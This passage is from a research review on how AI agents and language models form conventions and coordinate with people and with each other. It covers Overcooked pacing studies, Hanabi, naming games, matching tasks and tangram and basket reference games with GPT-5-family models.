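*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports two studies that tested the effect of pace separately from the effect of strategy. The team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, trained one Overcooked agent by self-play and used it in both studies. In Study 1, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In Study 2, it followed the same policy but waited between actions for times drawn from recordings of people playing together. The comparison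 groups were pairs of people and pairs of agents.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. Each played 20 rounds with the same kind of partner and earned $3 plus 20 cents per soup.

| | Study 1: agent at its own speed | Study 2: agent at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| **People in mixed teams** | 91 | 85 |
| **Pairs of agents against pairs of people** | Agents ahead | No significant difference |
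| **Mixed teams' score, as a share of the better unmixed team's** | 13% | 75% |
| **Balance of work (higher is more even)** | 1.27 | 1.39 |

In Study 1, mixed teams did worse than either pairs of people or pairs of agents. In the mixed teams, the person put more onions in pots, filled more dishes and served more soup than the agent, even though the agent was faster. The agent had trained only with a partner that acted as often as it did, so a person who paused would have put it in situations it had never learned to handle.

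At human speed, the partners began to specialise, although nobody had changed the agent's strategy or told either partner to take a role. The agent concentrated more on onions than on the other two jobs, while people did more of the dish-filling than the serving. The partners also shared the work more evenly, and the difference between the studies was fairly large (0.73 standard deviations).

The rise from 13% to 75% overstates how much the score improved. Pairs of agents had set the standard in Study 1. Slowing the agent slowed those pairs too, so the mixed teams in Study 2 had a lower standard to meet.

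At human speed, two copies of the agent delivered about as many soups as two people, but one agent and one person delivered about a quarter fewer. The agent's pace and skill can't easily explain this remaining gap, since both were now similar to a person's. More likely, the self-play agent still acted as if its partner would follow conventions from training, such as where to stand or when to fetch a dish.

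Part of the gap may come from who remained in the sample. Roessling and colleagues excluded people who had missing data, did not finish or did none of the cooking tasks. This left 124 of the 226 people recruited for human pairs, compared with 85 of the 109 recruited to play with the slowed agent. The remaining human pairs may have been unusually committed, which would make them hard to match. The two speeds were also tested in separate studies, so differences between the groups of participants could explain some of the change in how they divided the work.

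Pace works like a convention in that partners did well together when both were fast or both were slow, and badly when one was fast and the other slow. But it is less arbitrary than driving on the left or right, because people can't act on every frame, so the agent has to make most of the adjustment. Copying the average human rhythm is a crude way to do this. An agent could instead track how long its current partner takes and plan around that. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents at many speeds, which would treat pace the way Fictitious Co-Play treats skill.

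### Why people may prefer a partner that scores no better

The simplest explanation is predictability. A rule-based Hanabi agent such as SmartBot does the same thing in the same situation, so a person can learn what its hints mean. The Other-Play agent can have habits that a person would not guess. Misreading a partner is unpleasant even when it doesn't hurt the final score, because the person experiences each confusing hint but sees only the total score.

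Jha and colleagues studied people playing Overcooked with AI agents, using both behavioural measures and surveys. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent collided with people less often than any other agent tested, and people rated it both the most consistent and the most adaptive. An agent can be both if it reliably moves out of people's way.

This agent may have scored less than E3T because it got out of people's way. Jha and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to people will follow them into poor strategies. E3T may play more for the score, even if that means getting in someone's way. On this account, people gave higher ratings to the agent that let them play as they wanted, but the team delivered fewer soups as a result.

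People may also like partners whose intentions they can read. This is different from predictability. If an agent always takes the same strange route around a counter, a person can predict the route without understanding its purpose. Li and colleagues therefore asked people separately whether they understood the agent's intentions, whether it contributed to the team's success and whether the teamwork was good.

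Surveys alone are unlikely to show which of these matters most. The seven ratings in Jha and colleagues' trial were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.874, where 1 means perfect agreement), and someone who enjoys playing with an agent may rate it highly on everything. A better test would make an agent's intentions clearer without changing what it does. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* describes a version of Overcooked that makes this possible, in which a separate model predicts the agent's next few moves and the game shows them to the person as a trail of arrows and icons.

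How much each partner contributes also matters. People dislike a partner that does too little, as the complaints about agents standing by the onions show. They may also dislike a partner that leaves them nothing useful to do. Jha and colleagues point out that a team can score highly even if the agent does the whole task efficiently by itself or makes the person do all the adapting. None of these trials varied the person's share of the work while holding the score constant, so the evidence that people want to feel useful is still indirect.

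In some cases the score leaves out something the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more steps in that kitchen. A Fictitious Co-Play agent whose training partners all made onion soup interferes with this plan. The agent is pursuing its goal correctly, so making it more predictable would only help the person anticipate its use of onions.

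Predictability is the best supported of these explanations, because it fits the results from both games and the collision counts do not depend on anyone's opinion. However, the evidence comes from comparing whole agents that differ in many ways at once. The results also do not justify training agents to maximise ratings. An agent that always yields would never suggest a better way of working, and people might rate it highly because they never learn that one exists.

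### Short games, few kitchens and low stakes

Most of these trials show how well an agent plays with a stranger, with little time for the two to develop habits together. In GOAT's trial, each person played one round with each agent. Jha and colleagues' session, including several agents and surveys, took about half an hour. The 20 rounds in the timing study gave people longer to settle into roles, but still far less time than colleagues spend together. People's opinions of an agent might change with longer use: after a week, they might stop minding a quirk that annoyed them at first, or tire of flexibility they had liked.

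Participants were mostly crowdworkers, who tend to be used to learning small computer tasks quickly. They may be more patient with odd software, or more willing to adjust to it, than a cook or a nurse would be. Several trials used the same two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, which researchers choose because they are hard to coordinate in. A method can gain an advantage in these trials by suiting the bottlenecks of those two kitchens.

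Few of the trials included a human partner for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether an agent rated 5 out of 7 is a good teammate or only the best of those tested. Sarkar and colleagues, Roessling and colleagues, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did include one. In the 2026 study, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

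The stakes in these experiments were low. In the timing study, a lost soup cost the person 20 cents, and a collision in Overcooked causes only a brief delay. An agent can reasonably guess what its partner wants in these conditions and correct itself if it is wrong. People who enjoy working with such an agent in a game might want it to stop and check first if a wrong guess could injure someone.

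## Experiments on coordination among language models

Most of the game-playing agents above could learn about people only from a score or a few recorded games. Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of where people meet and what they call things, so they might share people's focal points without practising a game.

### Matching a partner's choice

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested tacit coordination in more than 20 models. They reused multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a study published in 2010. Each city had 14 questions, and players answered under three instructions: "pick" any option, "guess" the option a partner would choose, and "coordinate" by choosing the same option as a partner who was also trying to match. The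 main analysis covers seven models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download: three Llama models, two Qwen models and two sizes of GPT-oss. A supplementary test added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The *coordination index* is the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If n players answer and m_j of them choose option j, it is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If six of ten players choose Saturday, three choose Friday and one chooses Monday, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4. Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however many options there are. With five options, these ten players score 2, and perfect agreement scores 5. The table gives average scores.

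| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama with "culture" prompt | Qwen with "culture" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
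| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models' lead over people was clearest under "pick", where nobody gained by matching and people chose according to their differing tastes. People improved far more when they had a reason to match. In Nottingham their score rose from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", while Llama's rose from 2.21 to 2.50 and Qwen's from 1.99 to 2.14, so most of the models' agreement was already present under "pick".

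The table scores each model family separately. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly did better than the models in Nottingham under the "guess" and "coordinate" conditions. Like separately trained game agents, models agree less with models from other families than with those from their own.

The gaps between people and models were largest on three Nottingham questions. When choosing among five times of the week, people converged on Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which can't serve as a focal point when players see the list in different orders. When choosing among five prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33 under "coordinate", while the models most often chose chocolate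 and scored 2.71.

The "culture" prompt told a model that it came from Nottingham, or Amsterdam, and had a human partner from the same city. The models then chose Saturday night nearly every time, which raised the score on that question to 4.74, and both model families' average scores exceeded people's in both cities. The prompt did not help them choose among the states. It gave the model a local identity but also replaced the language model partner in the original instructions with a human. Scores also rose under the "pick" instruction, which mentions no partner, so playing a local accounts for at least some of the gain.

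Longer reasoning did not help. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. With the culture prompt, its reasoning sometimes led it away from the obvious answer. For example, when the options were the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but the model often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

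### Avoiding a match

When players choose from a list, they can easily fall back on an option's position. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked open questions instead, such as naming a city, a flower or a positive number. In November 2025 they asked 12 of these questions to 301 people in the United States and 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Some players could give any valid answer, some had to match a partner, and some had to avoid matching. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

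| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give any valid answer** | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| **Match your partner** | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| **Avoid matching your partner** | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were better than people at matching and worse at avoiding a match. Choosing at random usually avoids a match, since two players who each name a random month match only one time in twelve. But a model that always gives the same answer always matches its copy. Gemma 3 27B came close to this, matching its copy 92% or 93% of the time under each of the three instructions.

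Most of the other models did respond to the instructions. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do and 78.8% when they had to match, so they weren't just repeating a habitual answer. When they had to differ, they often concluded in their written reasoning, correctly, that they should choose something obscure. But copies of a model probably pick the same obscure answers. Matches became rarer when a model first listed many answers and then chose one at random. Raising the models' *temperature*, which makes their output more random, also reduced unwanted matches but made them worse at matching on purpose.

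Agents need to coordinate whenever they divide work. If two copies of a model are acting as cooks, for example, each may decide that the other will fetch the dish, and then neither fetches it.

### How a group settles on a name

*Naming games* test whether a group can create a convention when no option stands out. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran them with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. They used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The game works like this:

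1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in a shuffled order, along with a record of its last five meetings. The record shows what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got.
3. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the meeting to their records, and the program picks a new pair.

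The agents do not know that they belong to a group, and they get no reward for group-wide agreement. Most early meetings end without a match. In the two-letter version that Ashery and colleagues examined, agents almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. Once a letter becomes slightly more common, it therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it. Whole groups came to use a single letter with all four models, and so did groups of up to 200 agents.

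Some groups that seem to negotiate a name may already share a preference for it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 small downloadable models, and ten of them usually formed a convention. With five of the models, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 meetings, and every agent saw the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to establish a convention, up from 50, the fewest the test could register. They still settled on the same name as before, so they had been relying on a shared preference for that name as well as on its position. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their result.

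The models may also be reproducing the published outcome of naming games in their training data, as Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025. Bin Tareaf found that whether a model could name the experiment from its instructions did not predict its behaviour. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because a model may draw on text whose source it cannot name.

### A bias that no member has alone

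A group can favour a convention that its members do not favour when tested alone. In the version with two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By their third meeting, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups later settled on M more often than Q.

The bias comes from how the agents respond to a mixed record. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M, has failed twice, and it chooses M next 84.8% of the time. If the agents treated the letters alike, an agent with the reverse record (Q against M, then M against Q) would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but it does so only 45.1% of the time. In a group, this difference gives M a small lead, which grows as more agents record successes with M. A developer who tested agents one at a time, without a history, would miss the bias because it doesn't affect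 an agent's first choice.

### Memory and networks

In these games any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed neighbours. They ran 432 games of 1,600 meetings each, varying the shape of the network and how many of their most recent meetings the agents remembered (two, five or ten).

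Some of the networks were decentralised, with only a few steps between any two agents. The others, which the study calls centralised, had longer paths and often tight local clusters. More names survived in the centralised networks, because neighbours could agree among themselves and seldom met anyone who disagreed. Longer memory also kept more names alive in both kinds of network. Its effect on how quickly the number of names in use settled depended on the network. The table gives the number of meetings this took.

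| Meetings remembered | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 419 | 926 |
| **10** | 615 | 190 |

Agents with long memories in centralised networks settled fastest, but typically on several names instead of one. The success rate between neighbours was still 89% at the end of those games, so it doesn't show this split. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than others because they kept meeting different names. A newcomer could learn the local name and still fail to match agents a few links away.

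The full games used only one model, Gemini. As a check, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 recorded decisions to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice as Gemini 94% and 95% of the time, respectively.

### Overturning a convention

A *committed minority* is a set of agents that always use a different name from the rest, whatever their partners do. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment with people in which such a minority overturned the group's convention once it made up between 21% and 25% of the group.

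Ashery and colleagues found tipping points ranging from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. It took more committed agents to overturn the letter a group was already biased towards than to overturn the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the letter they were less biased towards abandoned it without any committed agents.

Bin Tareaf could measure a tipping point for seven of the 12 small models. Two tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while another two kept their convention even against a minority of 40%. None of the seven tipping points falls inside the human range, but 20% is very close to it, since one agent is about 4% of a group of 24. The human range comes from a single laboratory experiment, and Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from real societies that run from 0.3% to 40%.

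The evidence that models differ from one another is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ from people. Depending on the model and the name in use, a convention may be overturned by one agent that keeps using a different name, or may survive even when a large minority does so. A designer can't assume that a group of agents will withstand a few faulty or malicious members just because a group of people would.

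### Nine small games

Agents in a naming game can learn from many meetings. Hayler and colleagues tested language models in the zero-shot setting, and several of their games allow only one attempt. They told the agents that they would be judged with independently developed partners. The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed badly in each of nine tasks. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary instructions, and the second is for instructions that included the written principles described below.

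| Task | Coordination problem | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | Signal without a shared code, or reveal the animal | 9% → 0% | 53% → 0% |
| **Ad-Hoc Conventions** | Build a code over ten rounds | 16% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| **Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals** | The same, but the sender can't see which signal each button sends | 14% → 2% | 8% → 4% |
| **Tiny Hanabi** | Find the one best code for two cards | 10% → 18% | 23% → 5% |
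| **Tiny Hanabi Fixed** | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe action | 20% → 13% | 21% → 3% |
| **Brittle Bridge** | Take turns crossing a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 10% → 10% | 14% → 30% |
| **Narrow Tunnel** | Swap ends of a tunnel that has a one-lane section | 2% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| **Matrix Game** | Choose a row and a column that meet at a rewarded cell | 22% → 16% | 34% → 3% |
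| **Permuted Levers** | Agree on one of five identical levers over ten rounds | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

When paired with copies of themselves and given ordinary instructions, both models almost never failed in Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers, but they failed more often elsewhere.

Hayler and colleagues also paired different models in Cat and Dog, where removing the wall guarantees 5 points and a misread signal loses 10. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that nothing favoured one code over the other, but signalled anyway, reasoning that "light on" would usually stand for the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "light on" for dog, as an active warning.

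Some signals could not have worked with any partner. When Hayler and colleagues asked each model to play Alice 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt described its partner as an identical copy. With the copy, it behaved as if the two shared a code, but it had no consistent code and also turned the light on for both animals.

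Models that wrote a program for both players also coordinated badly with each other. In Cat and Dog, programs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs by different models played together. Many programs relied on ordering, with cat before dog. Some put on before off, so "on" meant cat, while others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "off" meant cat. Translation can also reverse the order of the animals, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

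### Mixed effects of more reasoning

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The next table shows how often each model, playing Alice, removed the wall at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score when paired with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. One explanation is that reasoning helps when a model considers what information its partner could have, but hurts when it searches for the most natural code, because a longer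 search finds more convincing justifications for an arbitrary choice.

General ability did not predict which models removed the wall either. Qwen3-14B removed it more than 95% of the time, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled instead. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Shared written principles

Designers who cannot agree on a code for every game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text for this purpose, called a *coordination-friendly definition*. In it, they instruct a model to reject any action that depends on a signal the model could swap for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles it could reverse. This is close to a verbal form of Other-Play, except that the model has to identify the symmetries itself.

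With this text in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, whichever of them played together. Examples of good coordination from three other games did not produce this result. Each pairing played only five games, so the evidence is thin, but the scores did not vary.

The principles can also make agents too cautious. They caused the under-coordination already described in Ad-Hoc Conventions, the ten-round version of Cat and Dog. In Brittle Bridge, they more than doubled Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate because each agent waited for the other to cross first. Yet its average score rose from −150 to −16 because the principles replaced every collapse with a delay. A collapse loses 1,000 points and each wasted turn loses only 1, so a single collapse in the 50 games would have pulled the average below −20. The failure rate doesn't distinguish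 long delays from collapses.

Hayler and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 improve the principles by trial and error. The result was one sentence that favours actions that make sense under several plausible readings and warns against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It worked better than the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast. Neither version raised scores in a small form of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

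Some of the principles can help even a partner who has never seen them. For example, anyone can name the animal once Alice removes the wall. But if the agents on the bridge reject every arbitrary division of roles, nobody goes first, so they need some way to break the tie.

### Why agreement among models need not mean agreement with people

Two groups can each agree perfectly among themselves without ever agreeing with each other. Aharon and colleagues tried a prompt that recommended choosing the option most unlike the rest. On the question about states, the models then converged on Ontario, the only option in Canada. They scored 2.86 in the "coordinate" condition, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had converged on Florida. On the question about prizes, the prompt led models to choose "win nothing", while people chose money.

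Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and recalculated the score. In Nottingham, under "coordinate", the mixture scored 0.87 less than people alone, or about 1.31 if people scored their usual 2.18. If half the answers came from each side, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two answers from the model a quarter of the time, and one of each the rest of the time. So

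1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × M + ½ × X,

where M is the model's agreement with itself and X is its agreement with people. M should average at least 1, the score for random choice, which means that X is at most about 1.03. The model matched people hardly more often than a random guesser would have. The culture prompt reduced the loss from mixing to 0.49 in Nottingham, and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

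Mentioning a human partner may not be enough by itself to change models' results. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were playing with "another person", the models' written reasoning changed noticeably, but on average their results hardly did.

Models coordinate more like people when the task itself contains a cue that both can use. In *Hint-Guess*, one player shows a card to tell the other which of several cards is the target. Hayler and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same strategies as people and did about as well. In the *Bargaining Table*, two players separately assign discs on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points over any disc they assign differently. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with recorded choices by students. These pairs earned about 61 points together, compared with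 51 for two students. The model's choices were much like those of a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player, and using distance as a focal point requires no local knowledge.

Knowing a human convention can cause failures. In the small Hanabi game, a common mistake was for the player receiving a hint to assume the "Good Touch Principle", a convention that every hinted card will eventually be played, when the player giving the hint was not following it. A model can learn from human writing that such a convention exists and still not know whether its current partner is using it.

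## Experiments with people and language models

Partners who can talk can make up a convention together instead of relying on ones they already know. Psychologists use *reference games* to study how people do this. One partner, the *director*, describes one picture from a set. The other, the *matcher*, sees the same pictures in a different order and picks the one that seems to fit. Many of these games use *tangrams*, figures that are built from simple geometric shapes and have no agreed names. One person may see a dancer where another sees a bird, and either name works if both partners use it.

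As the same pictures come back round after round, people describe them in fewer words. At first the director can't tell how the matcher sees a figure, so extra detail is useful. Once the matcher has picked correctly, both partners know that the description worked and that most of the detail is no longer necessary. Words take effort to write and read, so the pair drops them. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give the everyday example of someone who asks a first-time visitor to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", but next time just says "on the patio".

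How much people shorten what they say depends on the stakes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that air traffic controllers may need perfect accuracy, while strangers chatting in a checkout line only need to be polite.

### GPT-5 and the tangrams

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, so every figure came up five times. In each round, the director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure, and both then saw whether the pick was right. The partners swapped roles after each round. The 109 students in the final sample did not know whether their partner was a person, and GPT-5 received the same instructions.

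The table compares the first block of ten rounds with the last. Word overlap is the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of a figure, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "leaping dancer" and "leaping dancer with raised arm" share two of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per message | Word overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
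| **Two people** | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.43 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5** | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | About twice as high as for two people |
| **A person and GPT-5** | 54% → about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.30 |

Partners of the same kind did well and mixed partners did badly, as with game agents in self-play and cross-play. But the GPT-5 copies built their conventions during the game, as people do, instead of starting with a shared code. Their accuracy rose from 56% in the first block to 86% in the second and 99% by the fourth, though unlike people, they did not shorten their conventions.

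In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the problem was style. They added instructions telling GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. 142 people took part, in 32 human pairs and 39 mixed pairs for each version of the prompt. With the added instructions, messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people. Accuracy rose slightly compared with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but both accuracy and word overlap stayed well below the levels in human pairs.

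The new prompt was better at making GPT-5 seem human than at making it a good partner. In this experiment, 59% of its partners believed it was a person, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for actual people. Someone working with such a model might therefore expect it to understand shorthand that it doesn't.

### Why the mixed pairs fell behind

One possible explanation is that writing takes effort for people, while GPT-5 had no comparable reason to be brief. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, so mixed pairs may never have had much reason to settle on short names. The second experiment shows that effort can't be the whole explanation, because the new prompt removed the difference in length but most of the difference in accuracy remained.

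GPT-5 may also have made too little use of what had worked. A sensible director keeps a description that succeeded and changes one that failed. In the first experiment, directors reused more words after a success than after a failure, except when GPT-5 described figures to a person. With the new prompt, GPT-5 did reuse more words after a success, but mixed pairs still lagged behind.

Jones and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people and models see the figures differently. A classifier labelled 68% of the descriptions that people gave each other as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of those that copies of GPT-5 gave each other. The copies mostly described shapes or mixed the two approaches. The new prompt raised the share of analogies in mixed pairs from 24% to 53%. Even when both partners use analogies, though, a person may not see a dancer in the figure that GPT-5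 calls a dancer.

GPT-5 copies that used the new prompt were accurate, consistent and brief, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't easily explain the start of the first experiment. If copies of a model interpret the figures similarly, they should understand each other's first descriptions better than a person would, yet they began at 56%, almost the same as mixed pairs, and pulled ahead only as they learned.

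Memory could account for some of that. A model can look up the exact wording of an earlier description in its input, so repeating a 56-word description identifies a figure reliably even if it describes the figure poorly. Few people could remember ten descriptions of that length. This advantage should matter less with short messages, so memory is a weaker explanation for the second experiment.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 shortened its messages before people had worked out what the names referred to. The new prompt told it to shorten them as the game went on, and Jones and colleagues refined the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other, so the pace may have suited the copies better than people. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people and models the same first descriptions, some written by people and some by models, and testing who understands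 which.

### Baskets and free conversation

Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams and let the partners chat freely. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out from a set of 18. Partners kept the same roles for four rounds. The study covered 89 pairs, including 39 that paired a person with GPT-5.2.

| Director | Matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
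|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | **Person** | 80% | +4.0 |
| **GPT-5.2** | **GPT-5.2** | 92% | −5.3 |
| **GPT-5.2** | **Person** | 85% | −15.3 |
| **Person** | **GPT-5.2** | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

Because the roles were fixed, the results show that mixed pairs failed in different ways depending on who directed. When GPT-5.2 directed, it sometimes described the wrong basket or lost its place in the sequence, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked questions at first and then gave up. When a person directed, the pair put a lot of effort into confirming choices. In one game, the person adopted GPT-5.2's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket and shortened the description to "front facing rabbit with feet", but GPT-5.2 added the red eyes back when it confirmed the choice.

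Mixed pairs did badly in both studies, but the results for pairs of models differed. Copies of GPT-5 improved to 99%, while copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. To investigate this difference, researchers from both teams ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, reported in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Half the games used a prompt like the one in the basket study, with instructions to write concise but informative messages. The rest used one like Jones and colleagues' second prompt, with instructions to use only one or two words in later rounds.

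The explicit prompt cut the number of words per round by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, with descriptions such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and its accuracy was 97.5%. Both models stayed wordy when given the general advice to be concise. The researchers concluded that the prompts explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

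That explanation is convincing for length but not for accuracy. In the tangram study, copies of GPT-5 reached 99% accuracy with the original prompt, even though it did not make them brief. In the new basket games, accuracy was high with both prompts. Accuracy probably fell in the first basket study because GPT-5.2 could reread earlier conversations but not look at the pictures from earlier rounds, so it had the old names without the baskets they referred to. Jones and colleagues kept the earlier pictures available, and so did the new games. This explanation still needs a test, because none of the new games left the pictures out.

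Reasoning effort may matter as well. Zeng and colleagues had turned GPT-5.2's reasoning off to keep its replies quick. In follow-up games with reasoning on, copies of GPT-5.2 finished the fourth round at 92% to 100%. But there were only one or two games at each setting.

The same follow-up paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 8% when GPT-5.2 directed and 62.5% when Claude did. Each pairing again played at most two games, but the results suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to people.

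### Training a model to be brief and understood

Vaduguru and colleagues had more success with people, using a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained it in simulated reference games:

1. A speaker model sees four pictures and the game so far, and writes four possible descriptions of the target.
2. A listener model guesses the target from each description.
3. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and pairs it with each description that was longer or that failed.
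4. Training makes the speaker more likely to write the better description in each pair.

In games with human listeners, the trained model's messages shrank by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, while the listeners' accuracy rose. People also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of models that weren't trained to be brief. Rewarding both success and brevity mattered. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages grew by 7% over the game, and when they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

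The next table shows how the three studies with people differed.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues, first basket study | Vaduguru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictures to choose from** | 10 tangrams | 18 baskets | 4 photographs or tangrams |
| **Who describes** | Partners take turns | One partner throughout | Always the model |
| **Can the matcher reply in words?** | No | Yes | No |
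| **How the model learned to play** | Instructions | Instructions | Training |
| **Mixed pairs' accuracy** | Rose to about 70% | Fell or stayed flat | Rose |

Vaduguru and colleagues set an easier task. A rough description is often enough to pick out one of four pictures, and the model never had to understand a person's description. The listeners were all people, and feedback after every guess helped them learn. Directing isn't easy in itself, though, since mixed pairs in the basket study did worst by the end when the model directed. An important difference is that the trained model reused its earlier words and dropped unnecessary ones, whereas GPT-5.2 kept changing its descriptions. This matters because a person can learn an odd name for a picture only if the name stays the same.

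The training rule would need changing for tasks with higher stakes. It ranks any successful short description above a longer one, even if the short one only just identifies the target. This saves a few words in a game, but in a hospital a longer name that nobody could misread may be worth the extra second.

### Learning from television scripts

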